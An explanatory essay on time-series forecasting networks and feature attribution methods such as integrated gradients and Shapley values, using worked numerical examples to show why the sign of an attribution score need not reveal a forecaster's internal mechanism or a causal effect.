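# Do feature attributions reveal the mechanism of a neural time-series forecaster?

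## Forecasting networks and three meanings of "mechanism"

A time-series forecaster takes past values, such as hourly electricity demand or daily sales, and estimates one or more future values. Many forecasters are now neural networks. Training sets the thousands or millions of numbers inside such a network, and nobody can tell by looking at them why one forecast is high and another low. Analysts therefore use feature attributions, which give each past value a score for its part in a forecast. Many then infer a mechanism from the scores, saying, for example, that the model "suppresses" recent values. "Mechanism" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for a claim about one need not support a claim about the others.

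### Windows, lags and horizons

A forecaster's input window is the set of past values it receives. Lags count backwards from the end of the window, so lag 1 is the most recent value. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the model forecasts. Window and horizon lengths vary widely. Naviglio and Lillo (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics*, forecast a stock's next return from 20 lags of past returns and trade volumes. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, trained forecasters on windows of 336 steps, which is two weeks if the data are hourly, and tested them on horizons of up to 720 steps.

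Some papers number the inputs from oldest to newest. In the attribution charts of *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of volatility forecasters, position 1 is the oldest of 100 inputs and position 100 is the most recent, or lag 1. Anyone comparing charts across papers has to check the numbering first, because misreading it means mistaking the newest values for the oldest.

### Four families of forecaster

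The simplest family is the linear autoregression. It multiplies each past value by a weight and adds up the results:

forecast = c + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_L y_L

Here y₁ is the value at lag 1, L is the length of the window and c is a constant. The weights stay the same for every window. If w₁ is −0.3, raising the last value by 10 lowers the forecast by 3, whatever the other values are.

A recurrent network processes the window one step at a time and carries a summary of earlier steps, called its state, from each step to the next. In the best-known version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adjustable gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step and how much of the new value enters. An early value can affect the forecast only through this chain of updates.

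Transformers drop the chain and combine all positions in the window directly, through an operation called attention. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, show how close a single attention layer is in form to an autoregression:

forecast = a₁v(y₁) + a₂v(y₂) + … + a_L v(y_L)

The network learns the function v in training. The attention weights a₁ to a_L are nonnegative and sum to one. The network recomputes them for each window by comparing every lag with the most recent value. The most recent value therefore affects the forecast in two ways, as a term in the sum and through the comparison that sets the weights on the other terms. Chen and Wang warn against treating these changing weights as if they were the fixed coefficients of an autoregression.

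The newest family is the pretrained foundation model for time series, usually a large transformer. It is trained once on a large, varied collection of series and can then forecast a new series from its recent history without further training. Chronos sorts values into bins and continues the sequence of bins much as a language model continues a text, while TimesFM works on short runs of consecutive values. The accuracy of these models is still somewhat disputed. In a benchmark table that Chen and Wang compiled in July 2026, where a naive seasonal forecast has an error of 1, Chronos-2 reached 0.485 and the best network trained for the specific task reached 0.816. *t0* (2026), a report on another pretrained model, also puts the best pretrained models ahead of tuned task-specific baselines. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites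 benchmarks in which pretrained models are competitive with finely tuned ones but do not beat them. These findings may differ partly because of the choice of baselines and partly because test series leaked into the pretraining data, a risk that Chen and Wang stress.

Simple models have also done better than many people expected. Chen and Wang recount how DLinear, essentially one linear layer, matched or beat the early transformer forecasters on the benchmarks those transformers had used. Very different computations can therefore produce a low forecast error.

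### A chart with negative bars

An attribution is a score for one input and one forecast. It is positive if the input raised the forecast relative to a baseline (a reference input such as an average window) and negative if the input lowered it. *TSAE* (2026) notes that most of the widely used interpretability methods for time series explain forecasts at the level of the inputs.

Suppose a forecaster estimates a town's electricity demand for the next hour from the past 24 hours, and an analyst plots each hour's attribution score in a bar chart. Most of the scores are small and positive. The scores for the three most recent hours are negative, and the score for the latest hour (lag 1) is the largest in magnitude, at −6 megawatts. These three hours, which one would expect to be the best guide to the next, seem to have lowered the forecast.

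Naviglio and Lillo found a pattern of this kind for Apple shares. The largest scores were at lag 1, and positive past returns tended to get negative scores in the forecast of the next return. They describe this as "short-term mean reversion" but caution that the scores explain the model and are not causal effects. A chart like this also covers only one forecast horizon, so a negative bar for the next hour is no guide to the bar for the same hour tomorrow. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, argue that an attribution for a forecaster should show both when in the window an input acts and how its influence changes across the horizon.

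### Three things called "mechanism"

Researchers use "mechanism" loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of "mechanistic" in interpretability research alone, from a strict one that requires causal claims about a network's intermediate representations to one that covers the whole field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. This definition is helpful, but it fits a neural network and a financial market equally well, and someone looking at the demand chart could have either kind of system in mind.

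One possible meaning is the forecaster's response function, which is how its output depends on its input, including inputs it would not normally meet. An analyst using this meaning might write under the chart, "Raising the last value lowers the forecast." The statement does not describe what happens inside the network. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that uses a model to decide on loans. A rejected applicant wants to know what would have to change for the model to decide differently, so the mechanism of interest is the bank's model, whatever the true causes of default.

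"Mechanism" can also mean the internal computation, the steps by which the network's layers and units turn the inputs into the forecast. The caption would then be "The network subtracts recent values." This is closest to the strict use that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. They report that the researcher Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits inside networks from saliency methods, which produce scores like those in the chart, but for image classifiers.

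"Mechanism" can also mean the data-generating process, which is whatever in the world produced the series. The caption then becomes "The series reverts to its mean", which doesn't mention the network. Chen and colleagues give the example of biologists who train a model on gene activity to find out which genes govern a leukaemia patient's response to a drug. The biologists are not interested in the model itself, and many different models might represent the biology equally well.

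Researchers can easily slide from one meaning of "mechanism" to another without noticing. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers generally know they are describing a model, yet often imply that their findings also hold for the real-world phenomenon. In their example, a linear model predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their language grades with a coefficient of 0.77, which can be read directly as the strength of the association between the two. A neural network with more inputs cuts the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but a single large weight inside it might raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the other weights, and does not correspond to anything in the school.

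### A forecaster that watches a barometer

A standard philosophical example makes it easy to pull the three meanings apart. Air pressure affects both the reading of a barometer and the coming of a storm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out, while the barometer has no effect on the storm. Suppose a forecaster has only the barometer to go on and estimates wind speed a few hours ahead, in kilometres per hour, as

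forecast = 20 − 0.5 × (last reading − 1013)

with readings in hectopascals and 1013 as the normal level. At a reading of 993 it forecasts a wind of 30, and at 1023 a wind of 15. It predicts well, because the reading follows the pressure.

Now suppose someone turns the dial up by 10 hectopascals. The forecast falls by 5, but the wind does not change. Raising the last reading lowers this forecaster's prediction, even though high readings do not calm the wind. Accuracy tests would not have exposed this difference between the forecaster and the weather, because the forecaster works well as long as nobody touches the dial.

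The formula also doesn't determine how the network computes the forecast. One network might use a single unit that multiplies the deviation from 1013 by −0.5. Another might use two units, one that lowers the forecast when the reading is above normal and is otherwise inactive, and one that raises it when the reading is below normal and is otherwise inactive. Both networks return the same forecast for every possible reading, but they differ under ablation, which means removing a part and measuring the change in the output. Without its only unit, the single-unit network forecasts 20 for every reading. Without its low-pressure unit, the two-unit network still forecasts 15 at a reading of 1023 but gives 20 at 993, so it no longer predicts storms but still responds to fine weather. "The network subtracts half of the deviation" therefore describes the single-unit network well but is a poor description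 of what the two-unit network does when pressure is low.

The effect a model learns can even have the opposite sign to the true causal effect. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true causes, and trained a tree-based model to predict who would renew. The attributions linked larger discounts to a lower chance of renewal, although discounts slightly raised that chance in the simulation. This happened because the simulated sales staff gave big discounts to customers with little need for the product, and the model had no data on need. The model did capture the true effect of the regional economy, which was unrelated to the other inputs and to any hidden factors. Neighbouring values of a time series are rarely independent in this way.

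### What each caption would need as evidence

To test the caption "Raising the last value lowers the forecast", the analyst changes the value at lag 1, keeps the other inputs fixed and runs the forecaster again. For a linear autoregression, one such run gives the answer for every window. For an LSTM or a transformer, the answer can depend on the rest of the window and on the size of the change, so the analyst has to repeat the test across many windows and state the range over which the caption holds. Some of the altered windows will also be unlike anything in the historical record, such as a calm night with a sudden spike in its last hour. The forecaster's output on these windows is part of its response function, but it may matter little to someone who only cares about ordinary operation.

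To establish the claim "The network subtracts recent values", the analyst has to examine the network's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internal components and to intervene on them in a way that establishes cause and effect. In the electricity case, that would mean finding the units that carry the recent hours into the forecast with a negative sign, disabling them, and checking that the forecast rises by about the expected amount. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) describes interventions of this general type on a network that classifies time series.

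The claim that "the series reverts to its mean" needs evidence from the series, and a stronger reading of the claim needs more evidence. As a statistical statement, it means that values far from the average tend to be followed by values closer to it. An analyst can check this on the data without a network, starting with unit-root tests, which help detect series that wander without a fixed level to return to. The best forecast of a series that reverts to its mean in this sense can still put a positive weight on the last value. Suppose a series has a mean of 100 and each deviation shrinks, on average, to 0.8 of its size by the next step. The best forecast is 108 after a value of 110 and 116 after a value of 120, so it rises with the last value.

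The stronger version is that something in the world pulls the series back, so raising today's value would trigger a correction. Supporting this causal claim requires either an intervention on the series or explicit assumptions that can substitute for one. Chen and Wang make the same distinction in economics, where past interest rates may improve a forecast of inflation without establishing what would happen to inflation if the central bank changed the rate.

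## How attribution methods score each past input

The score a past input gets depends on the forecaster, the input window, and the formula used to compute it. Most of the common formulas agree when the forecaster is linear, but they can give the same input very different scores when it is a neural network.

### Baseline and completeness

An input raises or lowers a forecast only relative to another value it could have had. The baseline supplies these alternative values, and in the simplest case it is a single reference window.

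Take a linear forecaster with two lags, where x₁ is the value at lag 1 and x₂ the value at lag 2:

forecast = 0.8 + 1.5x₁ − 0.6x₂

Suppose lag 1 is 12, lag 2 is 10, and the baseline is 8 for both. The forecast is 0.8 + 18 − 6 = 12.8, and the baseline forecast is 0.8 + 12 − 4.8 = 8. Moving lag 1 from 8 to 12 changes the forecast by 1.5 × 4 = 6, and moving lag 2 from 8 to 10 changes it by −0.6 × 2 = −1.2. These changes are the attributions, and they sum to 4.8, the difference between the two forecasts.

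A method has completeness if its scores always add up in this way:

a₁ + a₂ + … + a_L = f(x) − f(b)

Here f is the forecaster, x the actual window, b the baseline and aᵢ the score of lag i. Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", and software manuals often call it "additivity". If a method has this property, a bar of −6 megawatts is one lag's share of f(x) − f(b), the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast. If a method lacks it, the bars may still rank the inputs, but their heights don't add up to that difference.

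It is hard to choose a baseline for a forecasting model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) recommends an input on which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. Electricity demand has no obvious equivalent, since zero demand would mean a blackout. Zero can also be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with an input for a person's sex. With an all-zero baseline, that input scores 0 under one coding of the two sexes and −10 under the opposite coding, although the two models are equivalent. A mean baseline avoids this problem, but if every step of the window takes the same mean value, the baseline is a flat line, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

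Many implementations therefore average the scores over a sample of baselines, such as 100 past windows. The averaged scores sum to the forecast minus the mean of the baseline forecasts, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out. For a nonlinear forecaster, this mean can differ from the forecast for the average window. For example, a model that squares its only input returns 0 and 4 for baselines of 0 and 2, so the mean of its forecasts is 2, but its forecast for the average baseline is 1.

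### Gradients and leaving one input out

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the forecast changes as input i changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the two-lag forecaster, the gradients are the weights, 1.5 and −0.6. In a network, they vary from window to window, so a gradient works as a weight only near the window where it is computed. Computing a gradient requires no baseline, but a rate of change is not yet a contribution to the forecast.

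Multiplying the gradient by the input turns the rate into an amount:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the two-lag forecaster, gradient times input gives scores of 18 and −6. They sum to 12, which is the forecast minus the constant 0.8. For a linear forecaster, gradient times input therefore scores each input against a baseline of zero, whether or not the analyst chose that baseline.

On a neural network, both gradient methods can give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. Nixtla, the company behind the forecasting library NeuralForecast, warns in its documentation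 of a related problem in LSTMs, whose gates use functions that flatten out at both ends and can have tiny gradients where the input matters.

Leaving one input out avoids gradients. The analyst replaces one input with its baseline value, runs the forecaster again and records the difference:

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

In the two-lag case, replacing lag 1 gives a forecast of 6.8 and replacing lag 2 gives 14, so the scores are 12.8 − 6.8 = 6 and 12.8 − 14 = −1.2. The method needs one extra run per input. Its weakness is that it replaces each input only while all the others stay in place. If a forecaster returns the larger of two inputs, both inputs equal 5, and the baseline is 0, replacing either one leaves the forecast at 5, so both score zero.

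### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs the flat-gradient problem by looking at the gradient all the way from the baseline to the actual window:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the window moves in a straight line from b to x, with every input a fraction α of the way to its final value. A program takes evenly spaced windows along this line, computes the gradient at each, and multiplies each input's average gradient by that input's change from b to x. In the tiny ReLU network, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, so the input's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

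Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up small changes along a path gives the total change. It holds for the exact integral, which a program approximates with a sum over steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues report that this usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Comparing the total of the scores with the difference in forecasts is a quick way to check whether the number of steps was large enough.

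The method is also implementation invariant, meaning two networks that return the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they compute it. For example, the one-unit and two-unit barometer networks would get the same integrated gradients.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The lags become the players and the forecast becomes the payoff. For any subset S of lags, let v(S) be the output when the lags in S keep their actual values and the remaining lags are absent, which for now means that they take their baseline values. The contribution of lag i to S is v(S with i added) − v(S), and the Shapley value is a weighted average of this contribution over all subsets that lack i:

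aᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (L − |S| − 1)! / L! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of lags in S. The weights come from averaging over all orders in which the lags can be switched, one at a time, from their baseline values to their actual values. The Shapley value of lag i is the average change in the forecast when lag i switches. The changes along any one order add up to f(x) − f(b), so completeness holds.

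*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized this idea under the name SHAP. It proves that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per input, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two further conditions. The first is that an absent input scores zero. The second, consistency, is that an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every subset. The proof takes v as given, so it does not determine how to fill in absent lags.

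They also compared the scores with people's intuitions. In one test, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the first symptom counted adds 5 and the second subtracts 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average of 5 and −3, which is 1. Participants' explanations agreed much more closely with SHAP than with two rival methods. This is evidence about how people like to divide credit, but it doesn't show how well the scores describe a network that nobody understands.

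Chen, Covert and colleagues describe three common ways to fill in absent lags. The first inserts values from a single baseline window. The marginal approach inserts values from many past windows, regardless of the present lags' values, and averages the outputs. The conditional approach draws the absent values from their distribution given the present ones, so when demand at 3 p.m. is high, it is more likely to draw a high value for 4 p.m. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but suggested approximating them by treating the inputs as independent. The marginal and conditional approaches can give different scores when inputs are correlated, as demand in neighbouring hours is.

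### Estimating Shapley values on long windows

An exact calculation requires the forecaster's output for every subset of lags. A 24-hour window has about 16.8 million subsets and a 336-hour window has more than 10¹⁰¹, so practical methods estimate the scores.

The simplest estimator draws random orders, switches the lags in one by one and averages the changes. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses regression instead. It writes each sampled subset as a row of ones (present) and zeros (absent), runs the forecaster on the corresponding mixed window, and fits a linear regression of the outputs on the ones and zeros. The coefficients are the scores. For this to recover Shapley values, each subset needs the weight

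(L − 1) / [ C(L, |S|) × |S| × (L − |S|) ]

where C(L, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full subset, which forces the regression to match the baseline forecast and the actual forecast exactly and so guarantees completeness. In a 24-hour window, a subset with a single hour has a weight of about 0.04, while one with twelve hours has a weight of about 0.00000006. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, report that on long windows these weights become too small for the computer to represent, and the method breaks down.

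Sampling also makes the scores random, so a score close to zero can change sign from one run to the next. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared how quickly several estimators converged when applied to tree-based models. With 10 and 79 inputs, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled subset with its complement converged fastest. With 280 inputs, which is fewer than many forecasting windows contain, methods that take more samples for the inputs whose contributions vary most did better.

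DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's structure. It builds on the earlier method DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both the actual and the baseline input and records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs. DeepLIFT divides each unit's change in output by its change in input to get a multiplier, then multiplies these backwards through the layers. In the tiny ReLU network, 1 − x falls from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 2, and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5. The steps before and after it each have a multiplier of −1, so the product is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives a score of 1. DeepSHAP computes the multipliers from the Shapley values of the network's small components and averages the results over a sample of baselines.

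Chen, Covert and colleagues class DeepSHAP as biased because chaining approximations for a network's parts does not generally give the Shapley values of the whole network. Running DeepSHAP for longer does not remove this error. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so its scores can differ between two networks that always make the same forecasts.

### Why the methods agree on linear forecasters

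In the two-lag example, leaving one input out gave the same scores as the direct calculation. This holds for every linear forecaster, f(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + w_L x_L. Switching lag i from bᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by

wᵢxᵢ − wᵢbᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

because all the other terms are the same before and after the switch and cancel. Leaving one input out measures exactly this change. A Shapley value averages the change over many subsets, but it is the same for every subset, so the average is the same number. For integrated gradients, the gradient equals wᵢ everywhere on the line, and multiplying by the distance gives the same result again. Hence

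attribution = weight × (input − baseline)

Villani and colleagues prove this closed form for the Shapley values of autoregressive models of any order. They give similar formulas for moving-average models, which forecast from past random shocks, but their derivation replaces each shock with the difference between two successive values, which is not valid for these models in general. For a sample of baselines, the formula uses their mean as the baseline value, as Lundberg and Lee noted.

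With a linear forecaster, an analyst therefore needs no sampling and can recover each weight by dividing the score by the input's difference from its baseline, which gives 6/4 = 1.5 for lag 1 and −1.2/2 = −0.6 for lag 2. For a neural network, this division gives only the input's average rate of effect on the forecast between its baseline and actual values, and that average depends on the attribution method.

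### Where the methods part

The methods give different scores when inputs interact. For example, the function f = x₁ × x₂² outputs 18 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, and 0 at the baseline, where both inputs are 0.

The gradients are x₂² = 9 and 2x₁x₂ = 12. Gradient times input gives scores of 2 × 9 = 18 and 3 × 12 = 36, which sum to 54, three times the output of 18. Leaving out one input at a time gives each input a score of 18, because removing either one makes the product zero, so their joint effect is counted twice.

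For integrated gradients, the point on the line at fraction α is (2α, 3α). The gradients there are 9α² and 12α², which average 3 and 4 over the line. Multiplying these averages by the distances 2 and 3 gives 6 and 12. A program that used 20 steps and took the gradient at the end of each would get about 6.5 and 12.9, which sum to 19.4 instead of 18. With 300 steps, the sum is 18.1.

The two inputs can be switched from zero to their actual values in only two orders. In either order, the first switch changes nothing because the other input is still zero, and the second adds 18. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is the average of 0 and 18, which is 9. KernelSHAP gets the same scores by regression. It fits two coefficients that must sum to 18 and be as close as possible to 0, the output when either input is switched alone. The best fit is 9 for each.

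| Method | Linear forecaster, lags 1 and 2 | Product x₁x₂², inputs 1 and 2 | Sum for the product (difference to explain: 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.5, −0.6 | 9, 12 | not an amount |
| Gradient times input | 18, −6 | 18, 36 | 54 |
| Leave one out | 6, −1.2 | 18, 18 | 36 |
| Integrated gradients | 6, −1.2 | 6, 12 | 18 |
| Shapley values | 6, −1.2 | 9, 9 | 18 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete here, but they divide the 18 differently. Shapley values consider each input only at its baseline or its actual value, and the product is zero unless both inputs are at their actual values, so each input gets 9. Integrated gradients raise both inputs together from their baselines, and the squared input accounts for twice as much of the growth, so it gets 12 and the other gets 6. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, a function that returns the smaller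 of two inputs, with actual values 1 and 3 and baselines of 0. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the input with value 1, while Shapley values split it equally. They call it "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". If an analyst reports that one lag matters twice as much as another, that ratio may therefore result from the choice of method.

### One score for each input step and each horizon step

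A forecaster with a window of L steps and a horizon of H steps makes H forecasts, and each has its own L scores. A window of 336 steps and a horizon of 720 give 241,920 scores for one series at one moment.

These scores can differ across the horizon even if the forecasts do not. Suppose the two-lag forecaster predicts two steps ahead by feeding its first forecast back in as the newest value. Substituting the formula into itself gives

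two-step forecast = 2 + 1.65x₁ − 0.9x₂

The forecast for inputs of 12 and 10 is again 12.8, and the baseline forecast is again 8. But the attributions are now 1.65 × 4 = 6.6 and −0.9 × 2 = −1.8 instead of 6 and −1.2.

Each observation also moves through the window, from lag 1 for one forecast to lag 2 for the next, until it drops out. Villani and colleagues sum an observation's scores over all the windows in which it appears, to find events that affected many forecasts. In their test on an LSTM trained on household electricity data, surges in the summed scores lined up with activity on the meters of particular rooms. WinIT, a method from *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021), likewise combines an observation's importance for the predictions that follow it within a set number of steps.

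### Scoring groups of steps

Grouping time steps reduces the computation needed. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks, whose state carries information forward from earlier inputs. Changing only the newest input would miss the influence of those earlier inputs, so TimeSHAP replaces values throughout the sequence with their training averages. It can score whole time steps, whole variables or single cells (one variable at one step).

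To shorten the calculation, TimeSHAP works back from the newest step, splits the sequence into an older and a newer part at each point, and computes the two parts' Shapley values from four runs of the model. At the first split where the older part's value is smaller than a set tolerance, it treats that whole part as a single input. In a network that Bento and colleagues used to detect bank fraud, this cut the sequences flagged as fraud to about 10% of their length. Because this rule uses only the older part's total value, that part can still contain large positive and negative contributions that cancel out.

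In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues question the assumption that the oldest steps matter least. Their method divides the sequence into shorter stretches, computes a Shapley value for each and shares it equally among the steps inside. On clinical data with 120 hourly steps, using stretches of ten steps cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP. One version uses fixed stretches and another slides a stretch along the sequence. A third, dynamic version starts with the whole sequence and keeps halving any stretch whose score exceeds a threshold. As published, this rule compares the signed score with the threshold, so it would never split a stretch with a large negative score.

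Equal sharing can also hide a negative score. If lags 1 and 2 of the linear forecaster form one group, the group scores 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 and each lag receives 2.4. The total is right, but lag 2 now appears to have raised the forecast. The analyst also chooses where the group boundaries fall. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of dividing a series into segments. It also adjusts each step's score for segment length so that the scores in a segment add up to the segment's score.

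*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) builds the grouping into the forecaster. Its model, SHAPformer, is a transformer that forecasts the next 168 hours of electricity load from the past week. It groups the past load into seven days and treats each additional variable, such as temperature, as a further group. It trains on windows with some groups missing, so it learns to forecast from whatever remains. To leave out a group, it blocks attention to that group's positions, so it needs no baseline values and no sampling. With so few groups, it can run every subset and compute the Shapley values exactly.

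On load data from a German grid operator, SHAPformer's typical forecast error was 265.9 megawatts, against 263.1 for an ordinary transformer. SHAPformer took longer to train, but explaining a forecast took 0.6 seconds, while a standard sampling estimator needed 484 seconds for the ordinary transformer. SHAPformer's exact scores cover whole days of past load, with no separate score for the latest hour, so it could not reproduce the three negative bars in the demand chart.

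### Masking segments in TIMING

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) modifies integrated gradients. With the usual zero baseline, every window on the straight line from the baseline to the actual window is a scaled-down copy of that window. The series keeps the same shape, so the method never measures how the model's output changes when the relation between one step and its neighbours breaks. Some of these copies may also be unlike anything in the training data.

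TIMING keeps part of the window at its actual values and scales only the rest up from zero. A mask M marks the scaled steps with 1 and the kept steps with 0. For a given mask, the score of a scaled step t is

a_t(M) = x_t × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_t (αMx + (1 − M)x) dα

where the products with M apply step by step. The algorithm draws masks at random, choosing a set number of segments with lengths between a minimum and a maximum, and averages a_t(M) over the masks that scale step t. Masking by segment preserves patterns that extend over several neighbouring steps, which masking of scattered single steps would break up. To save time, the program draws a new mask for each point on the path instead of computing a full integral for every mask.

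Jang and colleagues developed the method for classifiers, where f is the probability of the predicted class, but the formula applies equally to a forecast. The mask makes no difference in a linear forecaster, because the gradient is constant and the score is weight times input. In the product example, the mask changes the scores. When both inputs scale together, they score 6 and 12, and when only one of them scales, that input scores 18. If the two cases are equally likely, the average scores are 12 and 15. These sum to 27 although the output is 18, so this averaging can break completeness, and TIMING scores should not be read as shares of a forecast.

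### Scores for the forecast and scores for its error

All the scores so far divide the forecast among the inputs. Other methods divide up the forecaster's accuracy instead, giving positive scores to inputs that reduced the error. Charts of the two kinds of score can look identical, but their signs mean different things.

If the value following 12 and 10 turns out to be 9, the linear forecaster's prediction of 12.8 has a squared error of 14.44, compared with 1 for the baseline forecast of 8. The forecast is 14 with only lag 1 at its actual value and 6.8 with only lag 2 at its actual value, giving squared errors of 25 and 4.84. With the reduction in squared error as the payoff, the Shapley values are −16.8 for lag 1 and +3.36 for lag 2. Lag 1 has a negative value here because it raised the forecast and made it worse, although its Shapley value for the forecast itself is positive. The signs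 are the other way round for lag 2, which improved the forecast by lowering it.

In *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) define error-based scores of this kind, averaged over a test period. They replace an absent lag with the model's own one-step forecast of it, to keep the altered window plausible. In one test, they simulated a series with weights of 0.4 on lag 1, 0 on lag 2 and −0.5 on lag 3, and trained an LSTM on it. Lags 1 and 3 received the two largest relevance scores. Lag 3 is useful for forecasting because the model can learn its negative weight, so its large positive score is correct, but the score doesn't show that high values at that lag tend to precede low ones.

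Cardenas and colleagues also define scores based on the squared change in the forecast. These need no actual outcomes, but squaring removes the direction.

### Signed and unsigned methods

Leave-one-out scores, integrated gradients and Shapley values are signed, while several methods designed for time series produce unsigned scores that measure only how much an input matters.

Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced, gives each input a value m between 0 and 1. It replaces the input x with a blend,

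m × x + (1 − m) × (average of neighbouring values)

so an input with m = 1 stays as it is and one with m = 0 becomes a local average. For forecasting, the average can cover past values only. The program then searches for the mask that marks only a chosen fraction of the inputs as important and changes the prediction as little as possible, measuring the change by its square. An input that raises the forecast by 6 and one that lowers it by 6 have equal claims to a high m.

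*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduces FIT, which scores an observation by how far it shifts the model's predictive distribution. FIT uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the size of the shift but not its direction. Jang and colleagues class FIT, WinIT and Dynamask as unsigned methods, so a claim that a network "suppresses" recent values can't be based on their scores.

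In work on signed attribution methods, Jang and colleagues define a negative attribution as a sign that the input "suppresses the prediction score" of the chosen class. This describes the output relative to a baseline, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of the network's inner workings.

Signed scores also lose their direction when analysts summarise them by magnitude. *CNN-transformer-based model explained by SHAP and multi-head attention weights* plots positive and negative SHAP values for each of a forecaster's lags in red and blue. It also reports that the ten latest lags account for about 85% of the total magnitude, a percentage that would be the same if all ten scores changed sign.

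### What forecasting software reports by default

Accepting a tool's default settings still means choosing a method and a baseline. Nixtla's NeuralForecast defaults to integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline, but users can pick another method, such as KernelSHAP, sampled Shapley values or gradient times input. It returns the baseline forecast and a signed score for every combination of horizon step and input step. In a tutorial on monthly airline passenger numbers, counted in thousands, the baseline forecast is 396.1 and the model's forecast is 412.8, so the scores divide up the difference of about 16,700 passengers rather than the whole forecast.

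By default, NeuralForecast explains only the median forecast when a model produces a range of outcomes. If the user has it rescale each series before training, the scores stay in rescaled units and completeness no longer holds in the original units. Scaling also changes the meaning of zero, which is no demand in raw data but average demand after the mean is subtracted.

Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for forecasting* describes a different default, which is to compute sampled Shapley values using the median as the baseline for numerical inputs and the most common value for categorical inputs. The scores sum to the difference between the actual forecast and the baseline forecast. Google Cloud also reports each input's global importance as an unsigned percentage, and warns that attributions can change significantly with the choice of baseline.

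If the linear forecaster's inputs are 12 and 10, the data are unscaled and the median is 8, NeuralForecast's default would give attributions of 18 and −6, and Google Cloud's default would give 6 and −1.2.

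## What the sign of an attribution says

In a linear forecaster, a lag's attribution is its weight times the difference between the input and its baseline. The attribution can therefore be negative because the weight is negative or because the input is below its baseline. A higher input would have lowered the forecast only if the weight is negative.

### Contribution and effect

The sign of a contribution shows whether the actual value raised or lowered this forecast relative to the baseline value, while the sign of an effect shows whether increasing the actual value would raise or lower the forecast. Charts of Shapley values or integrated gradients show contributions, but people who write "the model suppresses recent values" under them usually mean an effect.

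With a baseline of 10, there are four possible combinations:

| Weight | Last value | Attribution | If the last value rises, the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 12 (above baseline) | +1.8 | rises |
| +0.9 | 8 (below baseline) | −1.8 | rises |
| −0.9 | 12 (above baseline) | −1.8 | falls |
| −0.9 | 8 (below baseline) | +1.8 | falls |

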